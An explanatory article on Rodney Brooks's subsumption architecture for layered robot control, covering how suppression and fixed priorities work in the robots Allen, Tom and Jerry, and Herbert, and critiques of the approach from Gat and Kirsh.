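# Subsumption and layered robot control: where fixed priorities between behaviours hold up and where they fail

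## Layers, suppression and priority: the terms explained

Subsumption architecture is a method of controlling a robot with layers of simple controllers that run at the same time. A layer can take over signals inside the layers built before it while they keep running. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced the method in 1986 for a wheeled robot that moved around a cluttered laboratory.

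The method settles which command reaches a mobile robot's motors, since a robot usually has several things to do at once but only one set of wheels. It may have to reach a doorway while keeping clear of the person standing in it. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, gave the example of a robot that inspects railway tracks. When a train approaches, getting off the track matters far more than checking the last ten sleepers of a section, but the robot must keep its balance the whole time.

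### Sense, plan, act

Until about 1985, most research on mobile robots followed a different design, sense-plan-act. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, divides it into three parts. The sensing system turns raw readings, usually from sonar or a camera, into a world model, an internal description of the objects around the robot. The planner uses that model and a goal to work out a sequence of actions, and the execution system carries them out. Information passes through the parts in one direction, and execution is easy because the difficult work is in the planning. Writers who count modelling as a separate step call the design sense-model-plan-act.

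Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s, set the pattern of perceiving its surroundings, planning how to reach a goal and then acting. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, call this combination revolutionary. But Shakey's builders had prepared the rooms it worked in. Brooks, in *New Approaches to Robotics*, describes floors bare except for large blocks and wedges, different paint on the different faces of each block, careful lighting, and dark rubber baseboards that gave the camera a clear line between wall and floor. Very little moved. According to Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, a "gremlin" did secretly shift a block during the experiments, usually once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not perceive the move itself, but it might notice the change later if it affected the step it was then carrying out.

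The Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels, moved about a metre at a time. At each stop it slid its camera along a track about half a metre long and took nine pictures. The program picked out 30 or so distinctive spots in one picture, searched for the same spots in the others, worked out their positions in space, and planned a path well clear of them all. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) reports a speed of one metre every ten to fifteen minutes, and about five hours for a 20-metre course. The Cart completed several such courses, swerving three or four times in each, and failed others. Even in a room without people, shadows moved with the sun during a long run, and Brooks notes that this confused the Cart's estimate of its own position.

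By Brooks's estimate, a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting often took one to five minutes or more. A person crosses a room in a few seconds, so the plan could be out of date by the time the robot moved. Gat adds that if one step of a plan does not turn out as the planner expected, the robot carries out the following steps in the wrong place. He calls this "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot and press the emergency stop.

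The slowness was partly due to the computers of the period, but the design also had a structural weakness. Its stages form a chain, so the robot cannot move until its builders have finished a version of every stage. A later change to one stage can force changes in the stages next to it.

### Layers that each run from sensors to motors

Instead of one long chain, Brooks built several short ones, each running all the way from sensors to motors. A *behaviour* is one such chain, a small controller that turns sensor readings into motor commands for one purpose, such as steering away from anything the sonar detects nearby. A *layer* is a group of behaviours that adds one competence to a robot that already works without it. For example, a layer might add wandering to a robot that could previously only avoid objects.

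Brooks's 1986 paper sets out eight levels of competence, numbered from 0. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects. At level 1 it also wanders around, and at level 2 it explores, heading for distant places that look reachable. The remaining levels run from building maps, through carrying out plans that change the world, to reasoning about how objects behave. In 1986 Brooks had finished only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

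The method depends on building the layers in order. The designer builds the level 0 layer first, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. The next layer reads data from the first and feeds its own data into some of the first layer's internal connections. The first layer keeps running as before and contains nothing that refers to the second. The robot therefore has modest abilities as soon as its first layer works, and the designer can test each addition on a machine that already moves.

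The layers do not share a world model. Each uses only the sensor data it needs. A later layer can leave out whatever an earlier one already does, which saves a good deal of work. Brooks gives the example of an exploring layer that has no obstacle avoidance of its own because the avoiding layer handles it. Later layers therefore depend on earlier ones, but not the reverse.

### Modules, suppression and inhibition

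A layer is made up of *modules*. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a small number of named states and moves to another when a particular event occurs. Brooks added a little memory and some timers to these machines. Depending on its state, a module sends a message, updates a stored value, chooses between two next states, or waits until a message arrives or a timer runs out. A wandering module, for instance, can wait ten seconds, send out a random heading and go back to waiting. No module in the 1986 design needed more than sixteen states.

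Modules send each other short messages over fixed wires. They share no memory and don't acknowledge the messages they receive. Each input line holds only the latest message, so a module that reads too late misses the one before. Brooks reports that modules lose messages quite often. This does little harm as long as newer readings keep arriving.

*Suppression* replaces a module's input. The designer attaches an extra wire to the input line, and a message arriving on that wire replaces the usual signal and blocks its source for a short time. For example, a wandering layer sends its own heading to the module that turns the wheels, replacing the heading from the avoiding layer.

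*Inhibition* acts on a module's output. A message on the inhibiting wire blocks that output for a short time and puts nothing in its place. For example, a module that is about to take pictures blocks the output of the wandering module so the robot stays still. Texts don't always distinguish inhibition from suppression. Brooks's 1986 paper defines suppression as acting on inputs, but elsewhere describes higher levels as suppressing the outputs of lower ones.

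How long a message holds the wire matters. In the first version, the designer set a long period in advance, and a single message held the wire for all of it. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes a better scheme. The clocks in most of his robots ticked every 0.04 seconds, and one message held a wire for two ticks, so a layer could keep control only by sending messages continuously. If that layer crashed or ran too slowly, its hold lapsed after 0.08 seconds and the earlier layer's signal came through again, without anything having to detect the fault.

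### Arbitration

*Arbitration* is any rule that determines what reaches the motors when behaviours conflict. If one behaviour calls for a left turn and another for a right turn, the arbitration rule determines which way the robot goes.

The simplest rule is *fixed priority*. The designer ranks the behaviours in advance, and the highest-ranked one whose trigger holds gets all of the control. A *trigger* is the condition that makes a behaviour eligible for control, such as an object within half a metre. If avoiding ranks above wandering, the avoiding behaviour drives the wheels whenever something is within half a metre, and the wandering behaviour drives them otherwise. Brooks describes subsumption as a fixed priority scheme. Yang (2023) reports in the survey *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* that most behaviour-based robots use a fixed order because it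 keeps the system simple.

A fixed priority order can still respond to circumstances, but only through the behaviours' triggers. On the railway robot, the behaviour that leaves the track can always rank above inspection because it controls the wheels only when the robot hears a train. The order then works only as well as the microphone and the chosen detection threshold.

A *reflex* is a fast behaviour that links a sensor reading directly to a protective action. The usual example is halting when an object appears straight ahead.

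*Command fusion* combines the preferences of several behaviours into one command. Suppose a goal behaviour rates a sharp left turn best and a slight one acceptable, while an avoidance behaviour rules out the sharp turn, rates the slight one acceptable and rates going straight on best. Fusion picks the slight left turn. Fixed priority with avoidance on top sends the robot straight on, and the goal has no influence. Fusion can work by adding up forces or by voting, in which each behaviour scores every possible command.

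The meaning of "arbitration" also varies. In his lecture notes *Command and Behavior Fusion*, Kaminka uses the word only for rules that pick a single winner. He treats fusion as the alternative and uses subsumption to illustrate the problem that fusion addresses. Huq (2006) makes the same distinction in a doctoral thesis but reports that the literature favours using the two together. The wider sense, which counts fusion as a form of arbitration, suits robots that use both methods.

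### Two opposite meanings of "higher"

A robot might have three behaviours: avoiding obstacles, wandering, and heading for a goal when it has one. Two common descriptions of this robot put them in opposite orders.

In Brooks's order, avoidance is at the bottom because the designer builds it first. Wandering sits above it, and heading for a goal sits above that. A higher layer is built later and has a more specific purpose, and its signals can replace those of the layers below. The goal heading replaces the wandering heading, and the resulting heading replaces the retreat that avoidance alone would have produced. Going by the diagram, every other layer can overrule avoidance.

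In the other order, avoidance is at the top, the goal comes next, and wandering is at the bottom as the default. Here a "higher" behaviour overrides those below it. Oates, Greensmith and colleagues (2010) illustrate subsumption this way in *The Application of a Dendritic Cell Algorithm to a Robotic Classifier*. Their low-priority module drives the robot forward at a constant speed, and a high-priority module takes over when it detects an obstacle and steers away or stops. They use Brooks's verb, saying that avoidance "subsumes" forward motion. Robohub's *Real-time behavior-based control* (2011) pairs a path planner with a high-priority avoidance behaviour. Yang's survey uses both orders within a few paragraphs, first calling obstacle avoidance a "top priority" and then describing Brooks-style layers with the basic competences at the bottom.

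When a person steps in front of the robot, the safety-first order protects them because avoidance controls the wheels until they have gone. In Brooks's order, the goal layer can replace the avoidance layer's heading, and nothing in the ranking prevents the new heading from pointing straight at the person. "Earlier" and "later" are safer terms than "lower" and "higher" because they describe only the order in which the layers were built, not which layer has priority.

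Whether a goal layer can overrule a safety layer without causing collisions depends on the wiring, which determines the signals the later layer replaces and those it leaves alone. The priority ranking does not specify this. On Allen, Brooks's first subsumption robot, the later layers changed the heading but left the halting reflex as it was. Goals sometimes need to overrule avoidance because a robot may have to squeeze between two obstacles or drive up to a table. If avoidance always wins and triggers easily, the robot never gets there.

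### Robustness and brittleness

*Robustness* concerns what still works when a part, a sensor or a layer fails. Brooks asked for a robot that relies on its remaining sensors when some fail, still behaves sensibly when its surroundings change drastically, and ideally keeps running when part of its processor breaks down. His layers contribute to this in one direction, since lower layers keep working when higher ones are lost. A robot that loses its exploring layer still wanders, and one that loses its wandering layer still avoids obstacles. Lecture notes from MIT (2005) call this "graceful degradation as upper layers are lost".

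When a lower layer fails, the layers above it may not compensate. Gat points out that smooth walls can reflect sonar so that no echo returns and the robot does not detect them. A robot that keeps no memory of the wall may then drive into it. The exploring layer does not help, because its designer left avoidance to the layer that has failed. Layers can also interfere with each other when they share hardware. Robohub warns that if a path planner and an avoidance behaviour share one processor, heavy planning may use up the computing time and delay avoidance, even though avoidance has the higher priority. Brooks's remedy was to give each new layer its own processor.

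*Brittleness* is the tendency of a fixed priority order to fail in situations its designer did not foresee, even when every part works. Yang names both obstacle avoidance and battery charging as top priorities, but a charging post is itself an object that the robot must drive up to. If avoidance ranks first, the robot stops short of the post each time and its battery runs flat. If charging ranks first, the robot reaches the post but may run into somebody standing in between. The designer can add an exception that switches avoidance off near the post, but must then decide what the robot should do when a person is standing there.

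## Allen, the first subsumption robot

Allen was a wheeled robot about 43 centimetres across and 76 centimetres high at its top platform. A ring of twelve sonar sensors around its body measured the distance to nearby objects, and two cameras sat on a tilting head. The robot could turn almost on the spot to face any direction before driving off. A small onboard processor exchanged readings and commands over a slow radio link with a Lisp machine, a workstation built to run Lisp programs. The Lisp machine ran the modules and simulated the many small processors that Brooks eventually meant to build.

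The wiring diagrams in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* show a command's path from the sonar to the wheels and exactly where a later layer can interfere with an earlier one.

### Level 0: retreating and halting

Level 0 has six main modules. Sonar discards invalid readings and turns the rest into a map of each obstacle's direction and distance from the robot. Two modules read this map. Feelforce treats every obstacle as pushing the robot away, more strongly the closer it is, and adds the pushes into one force. Collide checks only whether something lies straight ahead.

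The force goes to Runaway, which ignores it if it is small and otherwise sends Turn a command consisting of an angle and a distance. Turn rotates the robot through the angle and then passes the distance to Forward, which drives the robot. Turn ignores all new commands until the movement ends, so neither Runaway nor any later layer can steer the robot while it is moving.

Collide can interrupt the movement by sending a halt signal directly to Forward, which then stops the robot. Once the robot is idle, Forward resets Turn, and the next command can take effect. If the robot is already standing still, the halt signal does nothing.

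Runaway and Collide compensate for each other's limitations. If a person walks up to Allen, Runaway makes it retreat. If the retreat would take Allen into a cabinet, Collide stops it, and Runaway then sends a new command based on Allen's new position. Allen may need many of these short movements to get away from someone.

### Levels 1 and 2: wandering and exploring

Level 1 adds two modules. Wander produces a random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid treats that heading as an attractive force and adds the repulsive force from Feelforce. The sum usually points roughly along Wander's heading, but shifted away from obstacles. Avoid sends the result to Turn, where it suppresses any command from Runaway. If the resulting movement would take less than a second, Avoid sends nothing.

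Level 2 makes the robot head for distant places. Its modules work in sequence:

- Status reports whether the robot is moving or idle.
- Whenlook waits until the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It then inhibits Wander, so that the robot stays where it is, and starts a search for a corridor of free space.
- Look rejects poor candidates and passes a good one to Pathplan as an angle and a distance.
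- Pathplan sends a heading to Avoid, where it replaces the random heading from Wander.
- Integrate adds up the robot's movements since the search began, so that Pathplan can work out how much of the route remains.

Status needs information from inside level 0, so Brooks's practice departs slightly from his method. The method requires a first layer that contains nothing for the benefit of later ones. In an earlier version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, issued as an MIT memo in September 1985, Brooks admits he is "not completely happy" that a level 0 module has an output which only level 2 uses. The 1986 design still has such outputs. Brooks could leave level 0 alone when he added level 2 partly because he had already built the connections that level 2 would need into level 0.

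### Why a goal does not cancel avoidance

In Allen, a later layer replaces an earlier layer's signal in two places. Pathplan's heading replaces Wander's at the input to Avoid, and Avoid's command replaces Runaway's at the input to Turn. Pathplan's heading therefore affects the wheels only after Avoid has combined it with the force from nearby obstacles. The command that replaces Runaway's already includes the force that would have triggered Runaway.

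No wire from level 1 or 2 touches the connection between Collide and Forward, so Collide can still halt the robot if Avoid's sum points it at an obstacle. This can happen when the goal's pull is too strong or the obstacle has only just appeared.

Allen's safety depends on where the goal enters the wiring. If Pathplan sent its headings straight to Turn, the goal would replace avoidance altogether, and only the halt reflex would be left to prevent a collision, even though the layers would be the same and level 2 would still come last.

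Brooks's 1985 memo describes an earlier, riskier level 2 with two modules that are missing from the 1986 version. When a new goal arrived, one of them, Grabber, stopped the robot and blocked Wander, Avoid and Runaway. Brooks notes that for about two seconds the robot could not avoid anything approaching it.

The other, Straighten, turned the robot to face the right way at the end of a route. It sent its commands directly to the motors, because Avoid would have discarded such a small movement. It also blocked Collide's halt signal for 2.5 seconds, because an obstacle passing in front of the robot during the turn could have stopped it needlessly. Brooks considered this safe because a robot turning on the spot cannot run into anything, though he acknowledged that something could still approach it. The designer chose this exception and fixed its length, whereas ReflexArc, a humanoid controller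 from 2026, acquired its resistance to the reflex through learning.

In the 1985 version, a single module both turned the robot and drove it forward, so a halt signal interrupted either motion. The 1986 version split the work between two modules, Turn and Forward, and sent the halt signal only to Forward. This probably removed the need to block the reflex during turns.

### Adding up the forces

As a simplified example of Avoid's sum, suppose the goal pulls Allen straight ahead with a force of 1 and an obstacle *d* metres away pushes it back with a force of 1/*d*². Brooks used an inverse-square rule of this kind in 1986, but these strengths are illustrative.

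With an obstacle 2 metres straight ahead, the push is 0.25 and the net pull is 0.75, so the robot drives on. At 1 metre the push is 1 and the net pull is 0. At half a metre the push is 4, so the robot backs away with a net force of 3. Avoid also ignores small forces, so the robot stops a little before the balance point. If it ignored anything below 0.2, for instance, Allen would stop about 1.1 metres from the obstacle.

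An obstacle to one side makes the robot detour instead. If the obstacle is 1 metre away and 45 degrees to the left, its push of 1 splits into about 0.7 backwards and 0.7 to the right. Adding the goal's forward pull of 1 leaves about 0.3 forwards and 0.7 to the right, so the robot heads about 68 degrees to the right. As it moves past the obstacle, the push weakens and the heading swings back towards the goal.

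A gap between two obstacles is harder because their sideways pushes cancel while their backward pushes add up. If each side is treated as a single point and the robot approaches the middle of a gap 2 metres wide, the combined backward push never exceeds 0.77, so the pull toward the goal is stronger and the robot gets through. With a gap of 1 metre, the backward push rises to about 3.1, and the robot comes to rest about 1.3 metres short of the opening.

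If the designer cut the repulsion to a quarter of its strength, the robot would get through the 1-metre gap, but it would also stop half a metre from a single obstacle instead of a full metre. The designer sets the balance between reaching a goal and keeping clear as a number in advance, and no single value suits both an office doorway and a person standing in the way. Allen did squeeze between closely spaced obstacles, so its real forces must have favoured the goal more than the ones in this example.

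Brooks did not find the exact formula critical. In 1985 he had the repulsion fall with the fifth power of distance, so that far objects had almost no effect and near ones a very large one. In 1986 he used the square, and reported that the combination of retreating and halting worked with a wide range of force functions and without careful sonar calibration. He made that claim about level 0, where no goal pulls against the repulsion. Under level 1, the rough calibration made the robot overshoot slightly and end up in places where Runaway reacted.

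### The stall at a wall

The balance point in the example also occurred on the real robot. If the sonars misread the room, level 2 could choose a goal on the far side of a wall. Allen drove towards it until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled. Brooks reports that Avoid then issued no heading and the robot sat still, "defeated by the obstacle".

Whenlook ended the stall by starting a new search for a corridor after the robot had been idle for a few seconds, and Allen set off towards the new goal. Whenlook responds to idleness whatever the cause, including when the robot has finished its previous trip. It contains no test for a blocked route or an impossible goal.

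This solution is simple, but Brooks describes no record of failed goals, so a persistent sonar error could lead the new search to choose the same corridor behind the same wall. Allen could then keep driving up to the wall, stopping and searching again, without colliding or making progress.

### Why the top layer had to check the robot's position

In his 1990 account of Allen, Brooks writes that the physical robot did not "remain true to the desires of the upper layer". Pathplan sends a heading, but Avoid may change it, and no wire carries the changed heading back to Pathplan. If Pathplan calculated the robot's position from the headings it had sent, its estimate would soon be wrong.

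Allen handled this with *odometry*, which estimates a robot's position from how far its wheels have turned. Suppose the goal is 5 metres straight ahead, and Avoid sends the robot 30 degrees to the right for 2 metres to get round a chair. The wheel readings show that Allen is 1.7 metres forward and 1 metre to the right of its starting point, so the goal is 3.3 metres further forward and 1 metre to the left. Pathplan then sends a new heading, 17 degrees to the left of the original line, and a distance of 3.4 metres.

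Pathplan never receives the reason for the detour, and the same correction works whether the cause was a chair, a person or a push from Runaway. Whenlook resets Integrate when it starts a new search, so if Runaway moves the robot while level 2 is still looking for a corridor, the movement counts towards the new route. Level 1's way of avoiding things could change without any modification to level 2.

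The correction depends on accurate wheel readings. If a wheel slips, Integrate records a movement that did not happen, and Pathplan stops when it calculates that the robot is close to the goal, even if it is somewhere else. In simulation, Brooks gave every turn and forward movement a random error of up to 5 per cent, and the robot did not reach its goals exactly.

### How long a suppressed wire stays suppressed

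When Avoid sends a command to Turn, it also blocks Runaway's commands for a set time. The 1986 listing gives that time as 20.0, without a unit. The unit is probably seconds, judging by the 1985 memo. Its code gives Wander a delay of 10.0 and Grabber's block on Runaway a value of 2.0, which according to the text mean a new heading every 10 seconds and a two-second block. In that version, Avoid's hold on the motor command was 1.5. Brooks does not explain the increase.

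A 20-second hold matches Brooks's 1990 description of the old periods as long, but it is harder to reconcile with the overshooting he saw under level 1. Avoid sends at most one command for each heading it receives, and Wander supplies a heading about every ten seconds. Avoid would normally renew a 20-second hold before it ran out, so Runaway's commands would hardly ever reach the wheels, yet Brooks saw Runaway react. The unit is probably seconds, but the 1986 listing alone is not enough to be sure.

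If it is, and Avoid crashes just after sending a command, Turn accepts nothing from Runaway for up to 20 seconds. Collide still keeps Allen from driving into something ahead of it, but Allen does not back away from anyone approaching. A person walking at 1 metre per second covers 20 metres in 20 seconds. When the hold runs out, Allen behaves like a level 0 robot again.

With the later hold of two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds, the same person covers 8 centimetres. The shorter hold makes Brooks's claim about robustness much stronger. He argued in 1986 that the earlier layers would still produce sensible results if a later layer could not respond in time. With a 20-second hold, that was true only after a long and possibly dangerous wait.

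The 1986 Avoid module sends one command per heading, so with such a short hold it would lose control of the wire almost immediately. A designer who shortens the timer must therefore change the module too.

Timers of either length protect only against a module that goes silent. If Pathplan kept repeating the same heading, Avoid would still add the push of obstacles, and Allen would head for the wrong place without hitting anything. If Avoid kept repeating "straight ahead", it would block Runaway indefinitely, leaving only Collide to prevent a crash. A fault in Avoid, which combines goal and avoidance, is therefore more serious than a fault in Pathplan, which chooses the goal.

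### What the tests covered

The physical robot was not ready when Brooks wrote the 1985 memo, so all his results came from a simulator. To make it realistic, he let simulated sonar beams bounce off several walls or fail to return, and he added noise to the readings. Under levels 0 and 1, the simulated Allen wandered without hitting anything. For the 1986 tests of level 2, he replaced the vision system with a module that supplied two exact corridor descriptions, and in both runs the robot avoided a square obstacle on its way.

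By 1986 the real robot had spent a few hours moving around a laboratory and a machine room. Brooks reports that it hit no fixed or moving obstacles, but adds that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". He accepts that a fast object or a very cluttered room might cause a collision. In the 1985 code, Sonar produced a new map once a second, and a person at normal walking pace covers more than a metre in that time. If the real robot used a similar interval, a fast-approaching object would have left it very little time to react.

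Each layer produced the expected behaviour. Under level 0, Allen moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something came near. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives, because level 0 only made it keep clear of things. Level 1 made it set off in a random direction after a few seconds. Under level 2 it usually headed for the most distant point in the room. When people walked in front of it, it went round them and still reached its goal.

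Level 2 was incomplete when Brooks published the paper. He had planned a module called Stereo to find corridors by comparing images from the two cameras, but he had not built it, so he used a program that searched for corridors with the sonars instead.

The substitution made all three layers dependent on the same twelve sensors. Collide and Feelforce also both read the map that Sonar produces, so a fault in Sonar would disable both the halt reflex and the retreat. The wiring keeps the halt reflex independent of the goal but gives it no separate sensor data. Brooks planned to add touch sensors near the floor, which would have helped. He reports no trial in which he switched off a sensor or a module, although coping with such failures was one of his requirements.

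A few hours without a collision is good evidence that the wiring worked as Brooks intended, and that a robot with no central model could cross a real room with people in it. It is little evidence of how often Allen would have hit something over weeks of use. Brooks also ran no other control system on the same robot, so the test cannot show how much of the result came from the layers rather than from simple avoidance at low speed.

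### Tom and Jerry: the same scheme on one chip

Connell (1987) argued in *Creature Design with the Subsumption Architecture* that the constraints of the method lead naturally to very simple computation, and built a small, fast robot to demonstrate it. Brooks describes two identical robots from this work, Tom and Jerry. They were toy cars with three infrared sensors at the front and one at the rear. Each sensor gave a single bit showing whether something was within a set distance. The front centre sensor had a much shorter range than the two beside it.

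Three layers fitted on one programmable chip with 256 logic gates, the basic circuits that combine one-bit signals. Every connection carried one bit, and the chip could run at a few hundred steps per second. Allen's layers had needed a Lisp machine, though mainly to simulate many processors at once.

The cars' first two layers resembled Allen's. They made the cars move away from obstacles, halt when something was too close ahead, and wander. The cars were fast for the short range of their sensors, and cutting the power alone would not have stopped them in time, so the first layer also had to brake actively.

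When the front sensors detected something moving, the third layer suppressed wandering and drove the car towards it. The first layer's halt reflex stopped the car before it made contact. Together, the two layers made the car chase things and stay a short distance behind them, although no module contained an instruction to follow at a distance.

Brooks presents this as an example of independent behaviours that combine without any information about each other. It works because the chase should end just short of the target, which is where the halt reflex stops the car. With the same reflex, a robot that has to touch its target, for example to pick it up, would stop too soon.

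## Herbert, the can-collecting robot

Connell programmed Herbert after his work on the toy cars. Unlike them, Herbert had to touch its target, which meant driving up to a desk, reaching out and closing its hand on a can. In *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, Connell (1989) gives the robot the single goal of collecting empty soda cans and bringing them back. Herbert operated in an ordinary office that nobody had rearranged for it, with people moving about.

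### Forty behaviours on 24 slow processors

Allen had depended on a Lisp machine that it reached by radio. Herbert carried its whole computer on board, as 24 simple 8-bit processors that drew little battery power. Connell spread more than 40 behaviours across them. Herbert's wires were physical copper, whereas Allen's had only been simulated.

Thirty infrared sensors detected nearby obstacles, and the hand at the end of the arm had a few simple sensors. To find cans, Herbert used a laser system that cast a stripe of light over the scene and calculated distances from the stripe's shape. According to Brooks, the system covered an angle of 60 degrees out to about 12 feet (3.7 metres) and produced one depth image a second, 256 points wide and 32 high.

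The 256 columns give a coarse picture of a drinks can, which is about 6.6 centimetres wide. If they divide the 60 degrees evenly, a can one metre away covers about 16 columns, and a can at the limit of the range covers about four.

The processors could not pass such images to one another because each serial link carried at most ten 24-bit packets, or 240 bits, a second. At 8 bits a point, one link would have needed about four and a half minutes to send what the laser collected in one second. Brooks's group instead built a special memory that let four processors, linked in a chain, work on the image as it arrived. Each had time for about 30 instructions per point. A shared world model would have been hard to keep up to date on this machine.

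### What Connell changed

Brooks reports "absolutely no internal communication" among the modules that generate Herbert's behaviour. Each takes its input from sensors and sends its output to an arbitration network, which drives the motors. In Allen, by contrast, later layers connect to the inside of earlier ones, as when Pathplan sends its heading to Avoid.

One of Herbert's behaviours can replace another's command on its way to the motors, but it cannot change the other's inputs or read what it is computing. Connell describes the computation as "spatially local, stateless, and independent", meaning that each behaviour works from what is close by, keeps no record of earlier events and needs no help from the others.

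Brooks also credits Connell's work on Herbert with shortening the time a wire stays suppressed to two message periods, which would be about 0.2 seconds at ten messages a second.

With this wiring, the fixed order has to rank only the behaviours that drive the same motors. Commands to the wheels and the arm go to different motors, so neither has to override the other. But the isolation makes it harder to combine behaviours that do compete. On Allen, Avoid could bend the goal heading around a chair because it received the heading as input. On Herbert, a behaviour that approaches cans cannot pass its heading through one that avoids obstacles, so the designer has to let one override the other completely or build some avoidance into the approach.

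Herbert's task raises this conflict on every trip, because the can stands on a desk and the desk is an obstacle. As at the charging post, neither ranking is always right, so the designer needs triggers that distinguish the desk from a person standing in front of it. For example, the approach might override avoidance only while the nearest object is about as far away as the can.

### One can, from the desk to the hand

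While no can is in view, Herbert wanders through the office area, avoiding obstacles and following walls. When a can-like shape appears in the depth image, the object finder drives the robot until its arm is lined up with the can. The finder responds only to shape, so it cannot distinguish a full can from an empty one.

Herbert's arm starts to move when the shaft encoders, which measure how far the wheels have turned, show that the body has stopped. The arm behaviours receive no signal from the part that found the can, whereas in a conventional program that part would call the one that moves the arm. The arm's movement brings new objects within range of the sensors on the hand, whose readings trigger further behaviours. Together, 15 behaviours search the space in front of the robot, locate the can and pick it up.

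The grasp is a reflex. An infrared beam runs between the two fingers, and the hand closes whenever something breaks the beam, so the arm only has to bring the fingers to either side of the can. Once the hand has closed on something, the arm retracts. Herbert then finds its way home with a compass and its proximity sensors.

Because no step waited for a message from the one before, the sequence could begin in the middle. Brooks notes that a person could hand Herbert a can, and the beam would break, the hand close and the arm retract as if the robot had found the can itself. For the same reason, the arm could cope with many different cluttered desks without a plan for any of them.

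The grasp reflex never interferes with the goal because it fires when the approach should end, as Tom and Jerry's halt reflex did in a chase.

### What stopped wheels can and cannot signal

Brooks sees two advantages in passing control between modules through the state of the world. The robot can exploit a lucky event, such as someone putting a can in its hand. It can also respond easily to a change, such as an object approaching on a collision course, because no module holds an expectation about what should happen next.

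A stored message can also go out of date. If the finder had sent the arm the message "can ahead" and somebody then pushed the robot aside, the message would still be in the arm's memory although the can was no longer ahead. The wheel encoders would register the push as it happened.

However, Herbert's wheels also stop when a person blocks its way or a motor fails, and the encoder reading is the same as when it has lined up with a can. Going by Brooks's description, the arm would begin its search every time the wheels stopped unless some other condition held it back. On Herbert this mostly wastes time, since an arm that finds no can has nothing to grasp, but it would be dangerous on a robot with a saw at the end of its arm.

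The isolation of the modules can also be misleading. The wiring diagram shows no link between the wheels and the arm, but the arm starts only when the wheels stop. If a designer tried to improve the approach by letting the robot creep forward while the arm was reaching, the arm would never start, even though every module still worked and the diagram showed no cause. With 40 behaviours there are 780 possible pairs, and even without wires between them, any two may affect each other through the robot's movements.

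### How well Herbert worked

Connell calls Herbert "a working autonomous mobile robot", but Gat describes it as very unreliable and says there is no record of it ever completing a can retrieval without a fault.

Brooks says that Connell programmed Herbert to wander into offices and take cans from desks, but the results he lists are for parts of the task: obstacle avoidance and wall following, real-time recognition of can-like objects, and the 15 behaviours that found and grasped a can. He gives no count of complete trips, and the list doesn't include bringing a can home. A robot can do each of these things and still rarely complete the whole task.

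Small faults add up quickly over a trip. Suppose a trip has five stages: finding the can, approaching it, locating it with the arm, grasping it and returning. If each stage succeeds 90 per cent of the time, 59 per cent of trips succeed, but if each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, only 33 per cent do.

Herbert's design reduces this problem because a behaviour can restart as soon as its trigger holds again. If the hand misses and the can is still there, the arm can try again. With two attempts at each stage and a success rate of eight in ten per attempt, 82 per cent of trips would end with a can at home, although most of them would include at least one miss. Gat's standard of a flawless run is therefore strict for this kind of robot. Someone who wanted the cans cleared away would care more about how many arrived by evening, a figure missing from the public accounts of Herbert.

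If a can is just out of reach, a robot without memory repeats the same approach and failed grasp each time, because it cannot count its failures and give up. Allen had a similar weakness at the wall, where it could keep choosing the same impossible goal.

Brooks reports in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that Connell found his robot's compass indicated a different north in different parts of its territory, though the error at any one place stayed the same. A behaviour that turned the robot to a particular reading at a particular spot would therefore still work, but a robot that tried to hold one true heading across the whole area would drift off course. Stateless control tolerates this fault well because it only needs the readings to be repeatable.

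Gat also had a rival design to defend, and he offers no measurements of Herbert. His claim that there is "no record" of success is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate would be. He contrasts Herbert with Tooth and Rocky III, two small robots that ran dozens of trials without failing, but concedes that Herbert was far more ambitious.

### Had the design reached a ceiling?

Gat argues that Herbert marked the limit of what subsumption could do. He observes that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities by 1998, and he writes of an apparent "capability ceiling". He suggests that one possible cause is the architecture's lack of mechanisms for managing complexity. He bases much of this argument on other researchers' attempt to apply subsumption to a simulated aircraft.

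Part of that complaint, that upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, does not apply to Herbert, because Connell had ruled out such interference. If Herbert did reach a ceiling, the more likely causes are its lack of memory and the effects its behaviours have on each other through the world.

Memory is central to Gat's alternative. He sorts a robot's programs by the kind of internal state they hold, and arrives at three components that run at the same time:

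- The controller runs fast behaviours that keep little or no memory, such as following a wall.
- The sequencer remembers what has happened so far, and uses this to decide which behaviour the controller should run.
- The deliberator does slow work that involves predictions, such as planning.

Gat also asks that the controller's programs "fail cognizantly", meaning that they should detect their own failures. On a robot of this type, the grasping program would report that the hand had closed on nothing. The sequencer could then retry twice, for example, before moving on to another can. Herbert has no component that could make this decision.

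Connell moved in the same direction. According to Gat, three groups, including Connell's, arrived at very similar three-part designs at about the same time. Connell kept subsumption as the basis of his sequencer and placed a planner above it. He had built the most ambitious subsumption robot, so his choice to add a planner is better evidence for the ceiling than Gat's remark about the missing record. It is not conclusive, because Connell may have wanted a robot that could take on new tasks, which Herbert was never meant to do.

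### Brooks's case and Kirsh's objection

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks rejects putting a reasoning system on top of a reactive one. He compares such designs to the "horizon effect" in game-playing programs, where a program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead may make a delaying move that pushes an unavoidable loss just beyond its search depth. Brooks argues that a reactive component similarly improves the robot's performance a little but only delays the point at which the reasoning component's limits appear. He makes the argument in a few lines and does not test it against any particular robot.

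His positive argument is that little of everyday life needs reasoning. Most of what people do, he says, is routine activity in a fairly benign but changing world. Complete internal models of that world are impossible to obtain, and a robot can act competently without them. Many of its actions are separable, so coherent behaviour can come from parts that interact only through the world. Herbert's handover from wheels to arm is a good example.

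Brooks had also replied, in 1990, to the criticism that his robots could not be scaled up to do some further task. He said that nobody faults a medical expert system for being unable to climb mountains, and that researchers should let his approach grow in steps, as they let others. He was also wary of obscure test cases, since solving an unlikely puzzle makes a robot more complicated and so less robust. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but it does not help someone decide whether a robot with 80 behaviours will work.

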